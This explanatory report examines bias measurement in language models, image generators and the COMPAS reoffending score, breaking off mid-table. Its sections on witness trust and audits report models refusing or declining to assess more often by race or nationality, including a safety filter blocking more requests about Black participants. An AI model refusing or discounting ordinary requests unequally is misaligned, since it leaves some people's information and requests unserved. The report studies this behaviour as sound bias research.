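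A slope above 1 can look like bias against women in one job and against men in another. The curve for survey guesses in the previous section took a root of the true odds. Suppose that a model squares them instead:

| Women's true share of the job | Women's share of the profiles | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6% | −14 |
| 36% | 24% | −12 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 80% | 94% | +14 |

The same rule applies to men and women, so the table would not change if they swapped places. But an auditor who checked only the first job would report that the model leaves out women, and one who checked only the last would report that it leaves out men. If most jobs on the list were male-dominated, women would lose out on average.

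The second row shows that the intercept can mislead too. An auditor who measured the shift at the median occupation would find the model's figure for women 12 points too low, although this model doesn't favour either gender. The steep slope alone produces the gap, because women make up less than 50 per cent of the median occupation.

### What the audit found

These are the estimates with all four models pooled:

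| Group | Average gap across jobs (points) | Shift at the median job (points) | Slope minus 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | −31 | −32.1 | +1.13 |
| Hispanic | +17 | +9.4 | +0.43 |
| Asian | +12 | +3.4 | +2.10 |
| Black | −9 | −10.8 | −0.89 |
| Women | slightly positive | −6.1 | +0.17 |

The pooled shift for women is a poor guide to the individual models. GPT-4 shifted women's share up by 10.7 points, DeepSeek by 9.1 and Mistral by 6.9, while Gemini shifted it down by 7.6. The Gemini figure depends on the method. The main regression gives less weight to jobs that would strongly affect the fitted curve. These probably include some where Gemini greatly overrepresented women, such as software developers (85 per cent women, against a true share of 20) and engineers (78 against 15). Without this reweighting, the paper's coefficients put Gemini about 1 point above the true share.

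The slope for women, which looks close to 1, seems to be an average over the whole range of jobs. Women's true share runs from a few per cent to about 90 per cent, so this average could not rise much above 1.2, however steep the curve was in the middle. GPT-4's fitted curve gives 7 per cent women for a job where the true share is 20 per cent and 88 per cent for a job where it is 50 per cent, so a true difference of 30 points becomes one of about 80.

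The curve is steep because the models mostly choose one gender for each job and repeat it. In the median occupation, DeepSeek and Mistral gave the same gender to every profile, GPT-4 to 99 per cent of profiles, and Gemini to 89 per cent. Van der Linden and colleagues call this *modal* behaviour, after the mode, the most common value in a dataset.

A similar pattern appears when models link places with a gender. According to *SPAGBias* (2026), men make up about a third of US nursing-home residents, but the models gave them an average probability of 2.2 per cent. Women make up 27 to 37 per cent of the world's industrial workforce, but the models gave them 4.3 per cent in factories and industrial parks. The minority gender's true share is similar in both cases, and so is the very low probability the models gave it, as would be expected if a single steep curve related the two.

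Some results in the audit of occupations do not fit a single curve. In 27 of the 164 combinations of job and model, the model gave most profiles to the gender that is in the minority in that job, and in 20 of these that gender was women. Women are 23 per cent of chefs, yet all four models made most chefs women. For a job with that share, GPT-4's curve predicts that about 11 per cent of profiles would be women.

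The results for race are even harder to explain by a shared curve. Black workers hold about 11 per cent of the jobs in their median occupation. At that true share, the pooled curves give less than 1 per cent for Black workers, 19 per cent for Hispanic workers and 23 per cent for Asian workers. The difference is a conditional gap because the groups' true shares are equal at that point. The slope for Black workers is below 1 because of a floor effect, in which the curve stays near zero in most jobs, although such a slope would normally mean that the models dampen stereotypes. In the models' output, Black workers appear in substantial numbers in only a few jobs, such as security guard and bus driver.

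The shortfall of White workers is partly due to a difference in how people are counted. The official statistics count a person who is both White and Hispanic in both groups, while the models gave more than one label to fewer than 1 per cent of profiles. In the median occupations, about 79 per cent of workers are White and 18 per cent Hispanic. If nearly all the Hispanic workers also count as White, labelling them only as Hispanic would account for up to 18 of the 32 missing percentage points. The overlap cannot explain the shortfall of Black workers, because almost all Black workers would also have to be Hispanic.

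All these results come from one prompt. Asking for "a random engineer" or for a hundred engineers at once might produce more variety, and van der Linden and colleagues suggest testing changes like these.

### Where a shift can come from

Van der Linden and colleagues could examine only finished models, but Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, tracked a shift towards female characters during training. They used OLMo 3, whose developer publishes its training data and intermediate versions, and had four successive versions write stories about workers in 15 occupations, with prompts that didn't specify the workers' gender. The base model, which has learned only to continue text, already produced a higher share of women than in the 2025 labour statistics for nearly all of the 84 occupations considered for the study. Each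 later stage of training raised the odds of a female character, to 2.31, 2.77 and then 3.14 times those of the base model.

Multiplying the odds by 3.14 changes the share of women by different amounts in different jobs. A share of 10 per cent in the base model would rise to 26 per cent, 50 per cent would rise to 76, and 90 per cent would rise to 97. The shift left the stereotypes in place, with carpenters and mechanics still the least likely to be women.

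The cause is unclear. In the data for the first later stage, female words outnumbered male ones by only 7.7 per cent, and most mentions of the 15 occupations referred to men. Part of the first increase may come from the prompts, because the base model received the opening of a first-person description to continue, while the later versions received an instruction. The later versions all received the same prompt, so its wording cannot explain the rise from 2.31 to 3.14, but the uncertainty ranges for these figures overlap.

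### The bias amplification paradox

An earlier dispute about image generators centered on a mismatch between an audit's prompts and the training data. By 2023, several studies had reported that these systems amplify the gender differences between occupations. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, found this puzzling because a model learns to reproduce its training data, so it is not obvious why its images should show larger differences than the data contain.

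They studied Stable Diffusion 1.4, an image generator trained on captioned pictures from the web. To calculate amplification for each of 62 occupations, they measured how far the share of women in the generated images was from 50 per cent, then subtracted the same distance for the training images. In their example, women are 25 per cent of the engineers in the training images and 10 per cent in the generated images. The distances are 25 and 40 points, so the amplification is 15 points.

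Comparing the generated images with training images whose captions named the occupation gave an average of 12.57 points over all occupations. But the prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer", did not mention gender, while 59.5 per cent of the captions did. Caption writers are more likely to mention gender when it is unusual for the job. Captions gave the gender of 68 per cent of female mechanics and only 30 per cent of male ones. The full set of training images therefore had a higher share of women in male-dominated jobs than the images whose captions resembled the prompts. Among engineers whose captions did not mention gender, 10 per cent were women, the same share as in the generated images.

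Seshadri and colleagues then made the comparison fairer in several ways:

| Comparison | Average amplification (points) |
|---|---|
| All captions that name the occupation | 12.57 |
| Only captions that do not mention gender | 8.66 |
| Only captions worded most like the prompts | 6.76 |
| Both restrictions together | 4.35 |
| The training captions themselves as prompts | 0.68 |

The last figure is low partly because many captions state the person's gender, and the generator matched the stated gender 98 per cent of the time. For captions that did not mention gender, the figure was 2.05 points, which is a better estimate of what the model adds. With both restrictions in place, 1.11 points of amplification remained unexplained for prompts that asked for a photo of a face, and 8.72 points for prompts that asked for a portrait photo. The researchers also excluded from their average any occupations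 that leaned towards women in one set of images and towards men in the other.

Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues argue in *How I Met Your Bias* (2025) that "amplification" makes sense only with a stated baseline. Comparing a model's images with labour statistics, for example, cannot show whether the model amplified the skew in its training data or copied it. They also found that changing the settings used to generate images can raise or lower amplification without retraining the model.

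Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, labelled the people in a training set of about 400 million images. Across social categories such as "sailor", the share of women in the data predicted about 64 per cent of the variation in the share of women in images generated by two early versions of Stable Diffusion. This is good evidence that the skew comes largely from the data. It doesn't show whether the models amplify the skew, because a line with a slope of 2, which would mean amplification, can fit the points as closely as a line with a slope of 1. For text, *How far can bias go?* (2024) reports that an early OLMo base model closely followed the gender proportions in its training data but under-represented women in every occupation.

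Not all recent comparisons of images with labour statistics find exaggeration, although many use the word "amplification". In *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026), women are 82 per cent of US social workers but 22 per cent of those drawn by Stable Diffusion 2.1, and 92 per cent of hair stylists but 31 per cent of those drawn by a later version, SDXL. Exaggeration, meaning a slope above 1, would have raised women's share in both jobs. These models instead shift the shares strongly towards men, so correcting the slope would not solve the problem.

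Other models combine the two patterns. *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (2025) found that the share of men was 8.5 points above the global figure in stereotypically male professions and 2.9 points below it in stereotypically female ones. *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025) found that models from the Flux family exaggerated female majorities more often than they reduced them, while Stable Diffusion models did the reverse. The choice of country for the employment figures also matters. *BAFIS* (2026) compared images with German figures and found no increase in bias, unlike earlier work that used US figures.

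### The kernel of truth

People also exaggerate real differences between groups. According to the *kernel of truth* model, which economists and psychologists developed to explain stereotypes, they do this because a trait seems typical of a group when it is more common there than elsewhere, even if most members lack it. *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics* (Jeoung, Ge and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of red hair, which about 10 per cent of people of Irish descent have, compared with less than 2 per cent of people worldwide. This difference makes red hair seem typical of the Irish, so people overestimate how many of them have it.

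In the formula that Jeoung and colleagues applied to language models, *A* and *B* are the true averages of two groups, and γ (gamma) measures the exaggeration:

believed average of the first group = (1 + γ) · *A* − γ · *B*

This equals *A* + γ · (*A* − *B*), the true value plus a multiple of the true difference. If γ is 0, the belief is accurate. If γ is positive, the belief about each group moves away from the other group. When γ is positive and the same for both groups, the believed difference is 1 + 2γ times the true one, which is a slope above 1, and the midpoint between the groups doesn't change.

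Jeoung and colleagues took questions from a long-running US election survey, most of which ask people to place themselves on a seven-point scale between two policies. They used the answers of Democrats and Republicans to get each party's true average. They then asked several older models where each party stood, and compared the models' answers with human respondents' answers to the same question. The average γ was 0.44 for people, 0.89 for GPT-4, and 1.66 for both GPT-3.5 and Gemini.

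Suppose that Republicans really average 4.5 on the scale and Democrats 3.5:

| Judge | γ | Republicans | Democrats | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 1.0 |
| People | 0.44 | 4.9 | 3.1 | 1.9 |
| GPT-4 | 0.89 | 5.4 | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| GPT-3.5 and Gemini | 1.66 | 6.2 | 1.8 | 4.3 |

These estimates probably overstate the exaggeration. The survey respondents placed themselves on the scale, but the models and the human guessers placed "the Republican Party" or "the Democratic Party". A party's position may be more extreme than its average supporter's, in which case an accurate answer would still produce a positive γ. The comparison between models and people is fairer because both placed the parties. All six models had a higher average γ than people did, but the values varied so much from question to question that the ranking of the models is uncertain.

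### Simulated survey respondents

Companies and researchers now use language models as *synthetic users*, simulated people whose answers replace those of a real sample. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) tested two of Anthropic's Claude models and two of Meta's Llama models. They gave each model the demographic profile of a real respondent and asked how that person would answer questions from a US survey of social attitudes or a survey of values in 63 countries.

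A characteristic explains 0 per cent of the variation in answers if knowing it doesn't help predict a person's answer, and 100 per cent if it determines the answer. Political views explain about 10 per cent of the variation in attitudes to gender roles in the US survey, but 60 to 69 per cent in the models' answers. For confidence in banks, the figure is about 1.5 per cent in the survey and up to about 67 per cent in the models' answers.

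Models could make demographics too predictive partly because of the modal behaviour that van der Linden and colleagues describe, in which a model gives the likeliest answer for a person's group. If 60 per cent of one group and 40 per cent of another group of equal size agree with a statement, group membership explains 4 per cent of the variation in answers. A model that always gave the likeliest answer would have everyone in the first group agree and everyone in the second disagree. Membership would then explain 100 per cent of the variation, even if the model's estimates of both percentages were exactly right. Chen and colleagues' second prompt, which asked for the probability of every possible answer, is a useful check on this explanation. It brought the overall distribution of answers much closer to the human one, but the models still generally made demographics too predictive, so choosing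 the likeliest answer is probably not the whole explanation.

Chen and colleagues also looked at what would happen if a company or government used the answers to choose which group to target. In Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers, the typical gap between the highest and lowest groups was 2.3 times the real gap in the US survey and 2.5 times in the international survey. The model identified the wrong group as the most extreme in 50 per cent of US comparisons and 72 per cent of international ones.

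A steep curve cannot explain those mistakes, because it widens the gaps between groups without changing their order. Some of the mistakes matter little, since the "wrong" group may be almost tied with the right one. Others are serious, such as one on whether government or individuals should be responsible for providing for people. Real respondents with different levels of education differed by less than 5 points on that question, while the model's simulated respondents differed by 74, so the real difference accounts for very little of the simulated one.

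### Artefact or harm

When one curve explains the exaggeration, there is a good case for calling it an artefact, because the model applies the same rule to men and women. An audit can make the model look biased against either sex through its choice of jobs. The most likely answer may also be the right one for some requests. About 85 per cent of US engineers are men, so a user who wants one typical engineer has no obvious reason to complain if the model describes a man.

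The argument that this exaggeration is a harm starts from its effect when many people make the same request. Suppose two jobs have 1,000 workers each, and women make up 20 per cent of the first and 80 per cent of the second. The model that squares the odds would show 59 women in the first job instead of 200, and 59 men in the second instead of 200. Women would still make up half of all the workers, so the average gap would be zero, but about 70 per cent of the people whose gender is the minority in their job would be missing. Van der Linden and colleagues cite research that people who do not see others like themselves in a profession are less likely to think they could enter it. A company that relies on synthetic users can also lose money because of an exaggerated difference, even if the model treats every group alike.

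Both arguments can be right about the same model. Calling the exaggeration a harm does not mean that every picture has to match the labour statistics. Van der Linden and colleagues and Gadhia and colleagues both treat those statistics as a description of the workforce, not as a target. Some people will welcome a model that shows more women engineers than there are, but a uniform shift is an imprecise way to achieve this, because it also removes many of the few men among the secretaries.

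## Simulated patients and described witnesses: gaps that one shared curve does not explain

A shared response curve can explain many gaps between groups, but a curve that differs by group produces a conditional gap, which this report counts as bias. Educational testers call a version of this problem *differential item functioning*. *Analyzing Process Data from Computer-Based Assessments* (2026) defines it as people from different groups having the same ability but unequal chances of answering a question correctly.

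### Simulated depression scores

For *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations* (Keough, 2026), four inexpensive language models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and GLM-4.7) filled in psychiatric questionnaires as imaginary people. Keough combined five racial groups, four gender identities, three income levels and two relationship statuses into 120 personas, and worded each persona in two ways, one like a clinician's intake record and one like a person describing themselves. Each model answered 30 times for each version of each persona, which gave 28,800 responses in total. Keough instructed the models to give answers that reflected how common symptoms are among people of that description.

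The main questionnaire was the PHQ-8, which asks about eight symptoms of depression and gives a total between 0 and 24. Keough compared the totals with those of American adults in NHANES, a national health survey, from 2005 to 2018. The adults averaged about 3. The models overstated the average of every group with a benchmark by 2.8 to 5.5 points.

Part of the overstatement is probably unrelated to demographics. *The Average Patient* (2026) told 17 models, some of them newer, only a patient's condition and its severity. On most questionnaires the models reported nearly every symptom at a middling level, whereas real people with the same total more often answered "not at all" to some questions. On the PHQ-8, someone who gives the lowest answer above zero to all eight questions scores 8. In Keough's data, 87 per cent of DeepSeek's totals were between 5 and 9.

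If a model added 4 points to everyone's score, the differences between groups would stay the same as in the population. A shared rising curve could widen or narrow these differences but not reorder the groups. The differences are therefore a better test of bias than the averages.

The table below gives these differences for cisgender personas, with the four models pooled. The simulated figures are the survey averages plus Keough's overstatements. The low-income persona was described as having an income below $35,000 and being enrolled in Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes, so the table uses the benchmark that matches that description.

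| Difference in average score | Survey | Simulated | Predicted by one line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low income minus high income | +3.29 | +4.75 | +4.74 |
| Middle income minus high income | +0.89 | +1.29 | +1.28 |
| Women minus men | +0.94 | +0.84 | +1.35 |
| Asian minus White | −0.75 | −1.07 | −1.08 |
| Black minus White | +0.33 | −0.14 | +0.48 |
| Hispanic minus White | +0.24 | −0.04 | +0.35 |

The last column assumes one straight line for everyone, with a slope of 1.44 chosen to fit the three income groups. A line with two adjustable numbers will often pass close to three points, so the good fit for income is weak evidence. Still, the fit shows that the models' most striking error, overstating by 5.5 points for low-income people and 2.8 for high-income people, can be explained without a separate rule for low-income people. About half of the difference between these two groups disappears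 with the Medicaid benchmark, and a single steep curve can account for the rest.

The same line predicts the simulated difference between Asian and White people almost exactly, but it fails for the other racial groups. Black and Hispanic adults score slightly higher than White adults in the survey and slightly lower in the simulations. The difference between women and men shrinks, although the line predicts that it should grow.

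The models also disagree in ways the pooled figures don't show. An earlier version of the paper gives each model's difference between Asian and White personas for the first-person wording. DeepSeek (−0.90) and GLM (−0.98) were fairly close to the survey's −0.75, while Gemini about doubled it (−1.54) and GPT-4o-mini about halved it (−0.35). For each of the other two racial differences, two models shrank the gap and two flattened or reversed it. Gemini therefore widened one racial gap but narrowed or lost the other two. A single curve could produce that pattern only if it rose steeply up to White adults' average of 2.9 and then went nearly flat, or fell, over the next third of a point. The pooled income results show no sign of such a kink.

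A serious objection to reading the racial results as bias is that only the simulated comparison holds income constant. Keough's simulation pairs Black and White personas with the same income, gender and relationship status, while the survey compares all Black adults with all White adults. In the survey, low-income adults average about 2 points more than high-income adults. If the share of people with low rather than high incomes were 20 percentage points greater among Black adults than among White adults, income alone would put the Black average 0.4 points higher, which is more than the whole observed difference. A model that showed no gap between Black and White people of equal income might then be right. Settling this would require calculating the survey difference within income groups.

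The objection cannot hold for all four models, because their gaps for the same personas ran in different directions, and at most one direction is correct. But the differences are small, and the evidence that any particular model has a separate curve for Black patients is weaker than the paper's summary suggests.

### Survey years, benchmarks and multiple tests

Depression became more common after the survey period that Keough used, so he recalculated the benchmarks with newer data. The average for all adults rose from 3.14 in the file for 2017 to March 2020 to 3.97 in 2021–2023. With the newer benchmarks, the overstatements shrank by 0.9 to 1.3 points, and the smallest fell from 2.75 to 1.83, but none disappeared. Some of the rise may come from a change of method, since respondents now answer on a computer instead of to an interviewer and may be franker about stigmatised symptoms. That change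 affects the differences between groups in the table less than the levels, unless it affected one group much more than another, because an equal error in two averages cancels when one is subtracted from the other.

How far off the simulated scores appear also depends on which population the auditor compares them with. The simulated cisgender adults average about 7, which is 4 points above the general population, 0.6 above an internet panel and 5 below patients who were starting treatment for serious depression. The general population is the right comparison here because the instructions asked for typical members of a demographic group. NHANES offers no benchmark for transgender people. The earlier version of the paper used a figure of 15.6 for transgender women and reported that the models understated their depression by 5.4 points. Keough's revision drops the comparison, and without a trustworthy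 benchmark nobody can say whether the models' scores for this group are too high or too low.

All but one of the 34 tests in Keough's main family remained significant after he corrected for the number of tests. He gives this little weight, because with so much data even trivial differences are significant. He treats the 30 repeated answers for a persona as draws from one distribution, not as 30 people. The racial differences are also limited by having only four models. The pooled simulated gap between Black and White people was reliably below zero when Keough resampled personas within each model, but not when he allowed for the disagreement between models, so the safest reading is that the four models together produce no clear gap.

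Subtracting a fixed amount for each group would not correct the simulations. Adding up separate corrections for race, gender, income and relationship status misses the scores of particular combinations by about 0.4 points in either direction. These misses are *interactions*, effects of two factors together that differ from the sum of their separate effects. A scale with end points can create interactions by itself, so Keough repeated the analysis in log-odds. The interactions fell from 1.3 to 1.0 per cent of the variation between cells. They are real but small, and most of the models' response to demographics is additive.

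The models also connected symptoms differently across groups, even among simulated patients with similar totals. The difference was clearest between low-income and high-income patients and much weaker between races. Adjusting the totals cannot correct it, and it is unclear how much real groups differ in the same way.

### Reports of equal reliability

Much of the uncertainty about the simulated patients comes from the benchmark. An experiment can avoid this uncertainty by making the truth the same for every group. *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (Arnold, Calvo and colleagues, 2026) does this with a game in which a model decides how much to believe a witness.

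Each game uses one of two urns. Most of the chips in the red urn are red, and the same share of those in the blue urn are blue. The model knows this share and the prior chance that the game uses the red urn. It sees one chip, and then another participant draws a chip from the same urn and reports its colour. The report is true 80 per cent of the time, whoever makes it, but the model does not know this figure. It has to state how reliable it thinks the participant is and then estimate the chance that the chips come from the red urn.

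The researchers changed only the participant's description, using 22 versions that included "another participant", one who is left-handed, "a Black participant" and "a white elementary school girl". They tested six models from OpenAI and Anthropic, some at two levels of reasoning effort, which made ten set-ups. Each set-up faced the same urns, chips and reports and played 30 sessions per description, for a total of 6,600 sessions across the ten set-ups.

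Write *p* for the share of red chips in the red urn and *q* for the chance that a report is true. A participant can report red after drawing a red chip and telling the truth, or after drawing a blue chip and misreporting it:

chance of a red report from the red urn = *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)

chance of a red report from the blue urn = (1 − *p*)*q* + *p*(1 − *q*)

By Bayes' rule, a red report raises the log-odds of the red urn by the logarithm of the ratio of the first chance to the second. Suppose *p* is 70 per cent and the two urns start out equally likely. If *q* is 80 per cent, the two chances are 62 and 38 per cent, so the model should give the red urn a 62 per cent chance after a red report. If the participant never erred, the red urn's chance would be 70 per cent. If *q* were 50 per cent, it would stay at 50 per cent, because a red report would be equally likely from either urn.

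An answer of exactly 0.5 for reliability therefore discards the report. Arnold and colleagues count it as *declining to assess* the participant, and they have good reason to treat it as a separate decision. In every set-up, at most 1.4 per cent of answers fell between 0.5 and 0.6, whereas many would probably fall there if 0.5 only expressed extreme distrust. The prompt had described 0.5 as "no information", which might have led the models to choose it. Without that phrase they chose it less often, but the racial difference remained.

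Nine of the ten set-ups also combined the evidence almost exactly as Bayes' rule requires. For those nine, a description could affect the final estimate only through the stated reliability.

### Trust and refusals to assess

The raw gap in trust mixes two things. Let *π* be the share of sessions in which the model declines to assess a participant, and *d* its average trust when it does assess. Then

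overall trust = (1 − *π*) · *d* + *π* · 0.5

Each time the model declines, the participant loses *d* − 0.5. The researchers call the average loss, *π* · (*d* − 0.5), the *invisibilization deficit*, after a Latin American term for leaving Black and Indigenous people out of a society's picture of itself. The raw gap between two groups equals the difference in *d* minus the difference in these deficits.

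The deficits differed most for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna at high reasoning effort:

| | Black-described | White-described |
|---|---|---|
| Declines to assess | 46% | 9% |
| Trust when it assesses | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Loss from declining | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| Overall trust | 0.69 | 0.78 |

An auditor would find a gap of 0.04 in favour of Black participants after dropping the declined sessions, but a gap of 0.09 against Black participants with those sessions included. Only the split shows that the model rates Black participants slightly higher when it gives a rating but ignores nearly half of what they report.

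Base rates cannot explain this, because every participant's reports are equally reliable. The models could not know that, so rating a schoolchild lower than a professor might be a reasonable guess about children. But the racial comparison has the same mix of ages, genders and occupations on both sides. The higher trust in Black participants is also unlikely to come from the model discarding those it would have trusted least, because the difference stayed positive, at 0.01, even under the least favourable assumption about the missing ratings.

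The other set-ups behaved very differently. Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to assess about three-quarters of both groups, and GPT-5.6 Terra at low effort declined to assess White participants more often than Black ones (47 per cent against 35). Claude Opus 5 never declined and trusted Black participants slightly more. Claude Fable 5.1 often produced no answer because a safety filter stopped 66 per cent of requests with a Black participant and 41 per cent of those with a White one.

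The effect also depended on the word used for the group. When Luna declined to assess "a Black participant", it mentioned identity in 65 per cent of its explanations. In the Spanish version, its explanations mentioned identity in 70 per cent of cases for *afrodescendiente* and never for *negro*. A matched-pair audit that tests only one label per group can easily miss this.

### Equal averages from unequal treatment

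In one comparison the two parts cancelled. Luna at high effort declined to assess a Black male professor in 27 per cent of sessions and a White male professor in 10 per cent, but its average trust in both was 0.77. From these figures one can work out how much it trusted each when it did assess them. For 100 reports from each:

| | White professor | Black professor |
|---|---|---|
| Reports it assesses | 90 | 73 |
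| Average trust in these | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Reports it declines to assess | 10 | 27 |
| Trust in these | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Average over all 100 | 0.77 | 0.77 |

The Black professor gains 0.07 from higher trust and loses 0.07 from the additional refusals. With 30 sessions for each professor, the difference in refusals is about eight against three, which could be chance. The pooled difference is much less likely to be chance, with 69 of 150 Black participants declined against 13 of 150 White ones.

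Whether equal averages amount to equal treatment depends on how the estimates are used. In the earlier urn example, suppose somebody acts on a red report only if the model then gives the red urn at least a 60 per cent chance. If every assessed report gets the average trust, the model's estimate is 62 per cent after a report from the White professor and 65 per cent after one from the Black professor, so both pass the threshold. A declined report leaves the estimate at 50 per cent, which does not. The person would therefore act on 90 of the White professor's reports and 73 of the Black professor's, although the average estimate is 61 per cent for both.

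Average answers can therefore differ between groups even when the model applies the same rule to them, or match when it applies different rules. Even an auditor who knows that the true rates are equal has to look at the whole distribution of answers, particularly for many identical values at a neutral point such as 0.5.

### Scoring against the truth

Two obvious instructions increased refusals. Luna at low effort declined 34 per cent of Black participants and 13 per cent of White ones. With a warning that reports were not always accurate, these figures rose to 72 and 37 per cent. When told to treat the description as irrelevant, the model declined between 63 and 93 per cent of every group, including participants with no description.

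Arnold and colleagues then extended the game to twelve rounds with the same participant. After each round, the model learned whether the report was true and received a score of 1 minus the squared difference between its stated reliability and the outcome (1 for a true report, 0 for a false one). Always answering the correct 0.8 scores 0.84 a round on average, compared with 0.75 for always answering 0.5. By the last rounds, the gap in trust between Black and White participants with identical records was below 0.02 in four of the five set-ups.

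The two OpenAI models and Claude Sonnet 5 reached this equality only after initially declining to assess 80 to 100 per cent of all participants. They regained trust as the record grew. Opus instead started with more trust in Black participants and later corrected this. Scores without feedback about the truth did not have the same effect. With only those scores, Luna declined to assess nearly everyone and stayed at 0.5 for all twelve rounds. The improvement came from evidence about the individual participant, which is often unavailable when a model has to judge a stranger's message once.

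### Refusals that audits leave out

Many audits discard refusals before they measure bias. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (Kashif, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) tested what this leaves out, using questions about people with mental health conditions who were either American or North Korean. Of the three models tested, Llama 3.1 refused 43 of 60 questions about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans, while the other two refused none.

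Including the refusals did not reveal the problem. Llama, acting as a judge, found bias 2.4 times as often in completed answers about North Koreans as in those about Americans. With the refusals included, the ratio fell to 2.0 because the judge usually rated a polite refusal as unbiased, which made the group that the model refused more often look better treated. Bias measured with one word list did rise, but only because the list contained "can" and the software split "can't" in two. Kashif and colleagues recommend that auditors report each group's refusal rate alongside the bias in completed answers.

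A higher refusal rate can protect a group rather than disadvantage it. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models refused harmful requests more often when the target was Jewish, Muslim or transgender than when the target was Christian or male. The bias here is against the groups that the models more often write harmful text about.

Missing answers can also create or enlarge a gap. In *Who Gets Counted?*, Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026) asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to infer the race of North Carolina voters from their names, and compared its labels with the voters' self-reported race. Haiku gave a usable label to only half of the voters. Older Black voters were especially likely to be left unlabeled, so the Black voters who remained were younger on average than Black voters overall. Together with mistaken labels, this added 6.0 years to a true age gap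 of 4.3 years between White and Black voters. Filling in the missing labels with another tool removed the error caused by refusals, but not the error caused by wrong labels.

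## The COMPAS reoffending score

COMPAS is a commercial score that American courts use to judge how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. In 2016 journalists reported that it was biased against Black defendants, and its developer and several researchers replied that it was not. Both sides used the same records and agreed on most of the numbers, but the journalists compared Black and white defendants whose later behaviour was the same, while their critics compared those with the same score.

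Northpointe, now called Equivant, developed COMPAS. After an arrest, pretrial staff go through a questionnaire of more than 130 questions with the defendant, and software turns the answers into scores from 1 to 10. Race is not an input. Scores of 1 to 4 are labeled "low", 5 to 7 "medium" and 8 to 10 "high".

### ProPublica's audit

The journalists worked for ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, which described their method in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. They obtained the scores of all 18,610 people assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014 through a public records request. The county used the score mainly to decide whom to release before trial, so the journalists kept only the 11,757 people assessed at that stage. They searched public records for new offences up to 1 April 2016, matching people by name and date of birth. They found errors in just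 under 4 per cent of 400 randomly chosen cases.

ProPublica counted people as reoffending if police arrested them for a new offence within two years, and ignored traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court hearing. "Reoffend" has this meaning below unless the text says otherwise. Any medium or high score counted as a flag. These are the results for Black and white defendants:

| | Black | White |
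|---|---|---|
| Flagged, reoffended | 1,369 | 505 |
| Flagged, did not reoffend | 805 | 349 |
| Not flagged, reoffended | 532 | 461 |
| Not flagged, did not reoffend | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

Among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to be flagged. Among those who did reoffend, white defendants were much more likely than Black defendants to have a low score. Both kinds of error favoured white defendants. When ProPublica used a stricter definition of a flag, counting only scores of 8 or more, Black defendants were still three times as likely as white defendants to be wrongly rated high risk.

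ProPublica also fitted a statistical model that compared defendants of the same sex, age band, number of earlier offences, type of charge and later reoffending. Black defendants were still 45 per cent more likely than white defendants to get a medium or high score. Holding these factors constant makes the result look like stronger evidence of bias, but the model has two weaknesses. It leaves out most of the questionnaire, so some of the difference may come from other answers that help to predict reoffending. It also uses only three age bands, although age affected the score a great deal. If scores keep falling with age inside each band, and the Black defendants in a band are younger on average, the model's estimate of the effect of race will include part of the effect of age.

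### The developer's reply and the rejoinder

Northpointe replied that ProPublica had used the wrong measure. As Chouldechova (2017) recounts in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, the company looked at the positive predictive value and found it about equal for the two races. ProPublica's own counts support this: 63 per cent of flagged Black defendants and 59 per cent of flagged white defendants reoffended. Among people with low scores, 35 per cent of Black defendants and 29 per cent of white defendants reoffended. If COMPAS had exaggerated the risk of Black defendants, they should have reoffended less often than white defendants with the same label, but they did so slightly more often.

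In their rejoinder, *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, criminal justice researchers Flores, Lowenkamp and Bechtel tested COMPAS by a standard from educational and psychological testing. Under that standard, a test is free of predictive bias if a given score predicts the same result for every group. They fitted a model that predicted reoffending from age, gender and the COMPAS score. Neither adding race nor letting the effect of the score differ by race significantly improved the predictions. COMPAS was therefore roughly calibrated for race. Because its scores are not percentages, this means only that people with the same score reoffended at about the same rate in each racial group.

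Some of the rejoinder's other criticisms are weaker. Flores and colleagues object that Northpointe designed the reoffending score for people on probation, not people awaiting trial. But Broward County was using it on people awaiting trial, so it was reasonable to audit it on them. They also object that ProPublica reduced three risk categories to two, but the gap in error rates persists at higher cut-offs.

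The rejoinder makes a stronger case against the claim that the score worked differently by race. ProPublica had found that high-risk white defendants were 3.61 times as likely to reoffend as low-risk white defendants, while the corresponding figure for Black defendants was 2.99. This difference fell just short of the usual standard of statistical significance, in a sample of more than 10,000 people. The ratios also depend on how often low-risk people reoffend. In the rejoinder's figures, high-risk defendants reoffended at almost the same rate in both groups, 73 per cent for white defendants and 75 per cent for Black defendants. The ratio is smaller for Black defendants because 35 per cent of low-risk Black defendants reoffended, compared with 29 per cent of low-risk white defendants.

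The main disagreement was over whether to compare people with the same outcome or people with the same score. As in the loan table, the two comparisons can give different answers. Of 100 people who each have a 60 per cent risk of reoffending, about 40 will not reoffend, and ProPublica's method counts all 40 as false positives even though the risk estimate was right.

### An error in the data

In *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, the economist Barenstein (2019) found that both sides had used flawed data. The records ended on 1 April 2016, so they could cover two full years only for people scored by 1 April 2014. ProPublica removed people scored after that date if they had not reoffended, but kept them if they had. Its data therefore contained 998 extra reoffenders, which raised the base rate of reoffending for all defendants from 36.2 to 45.1 per cent.

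| | Black, published | Black, corrected | White, published | White, corrected |
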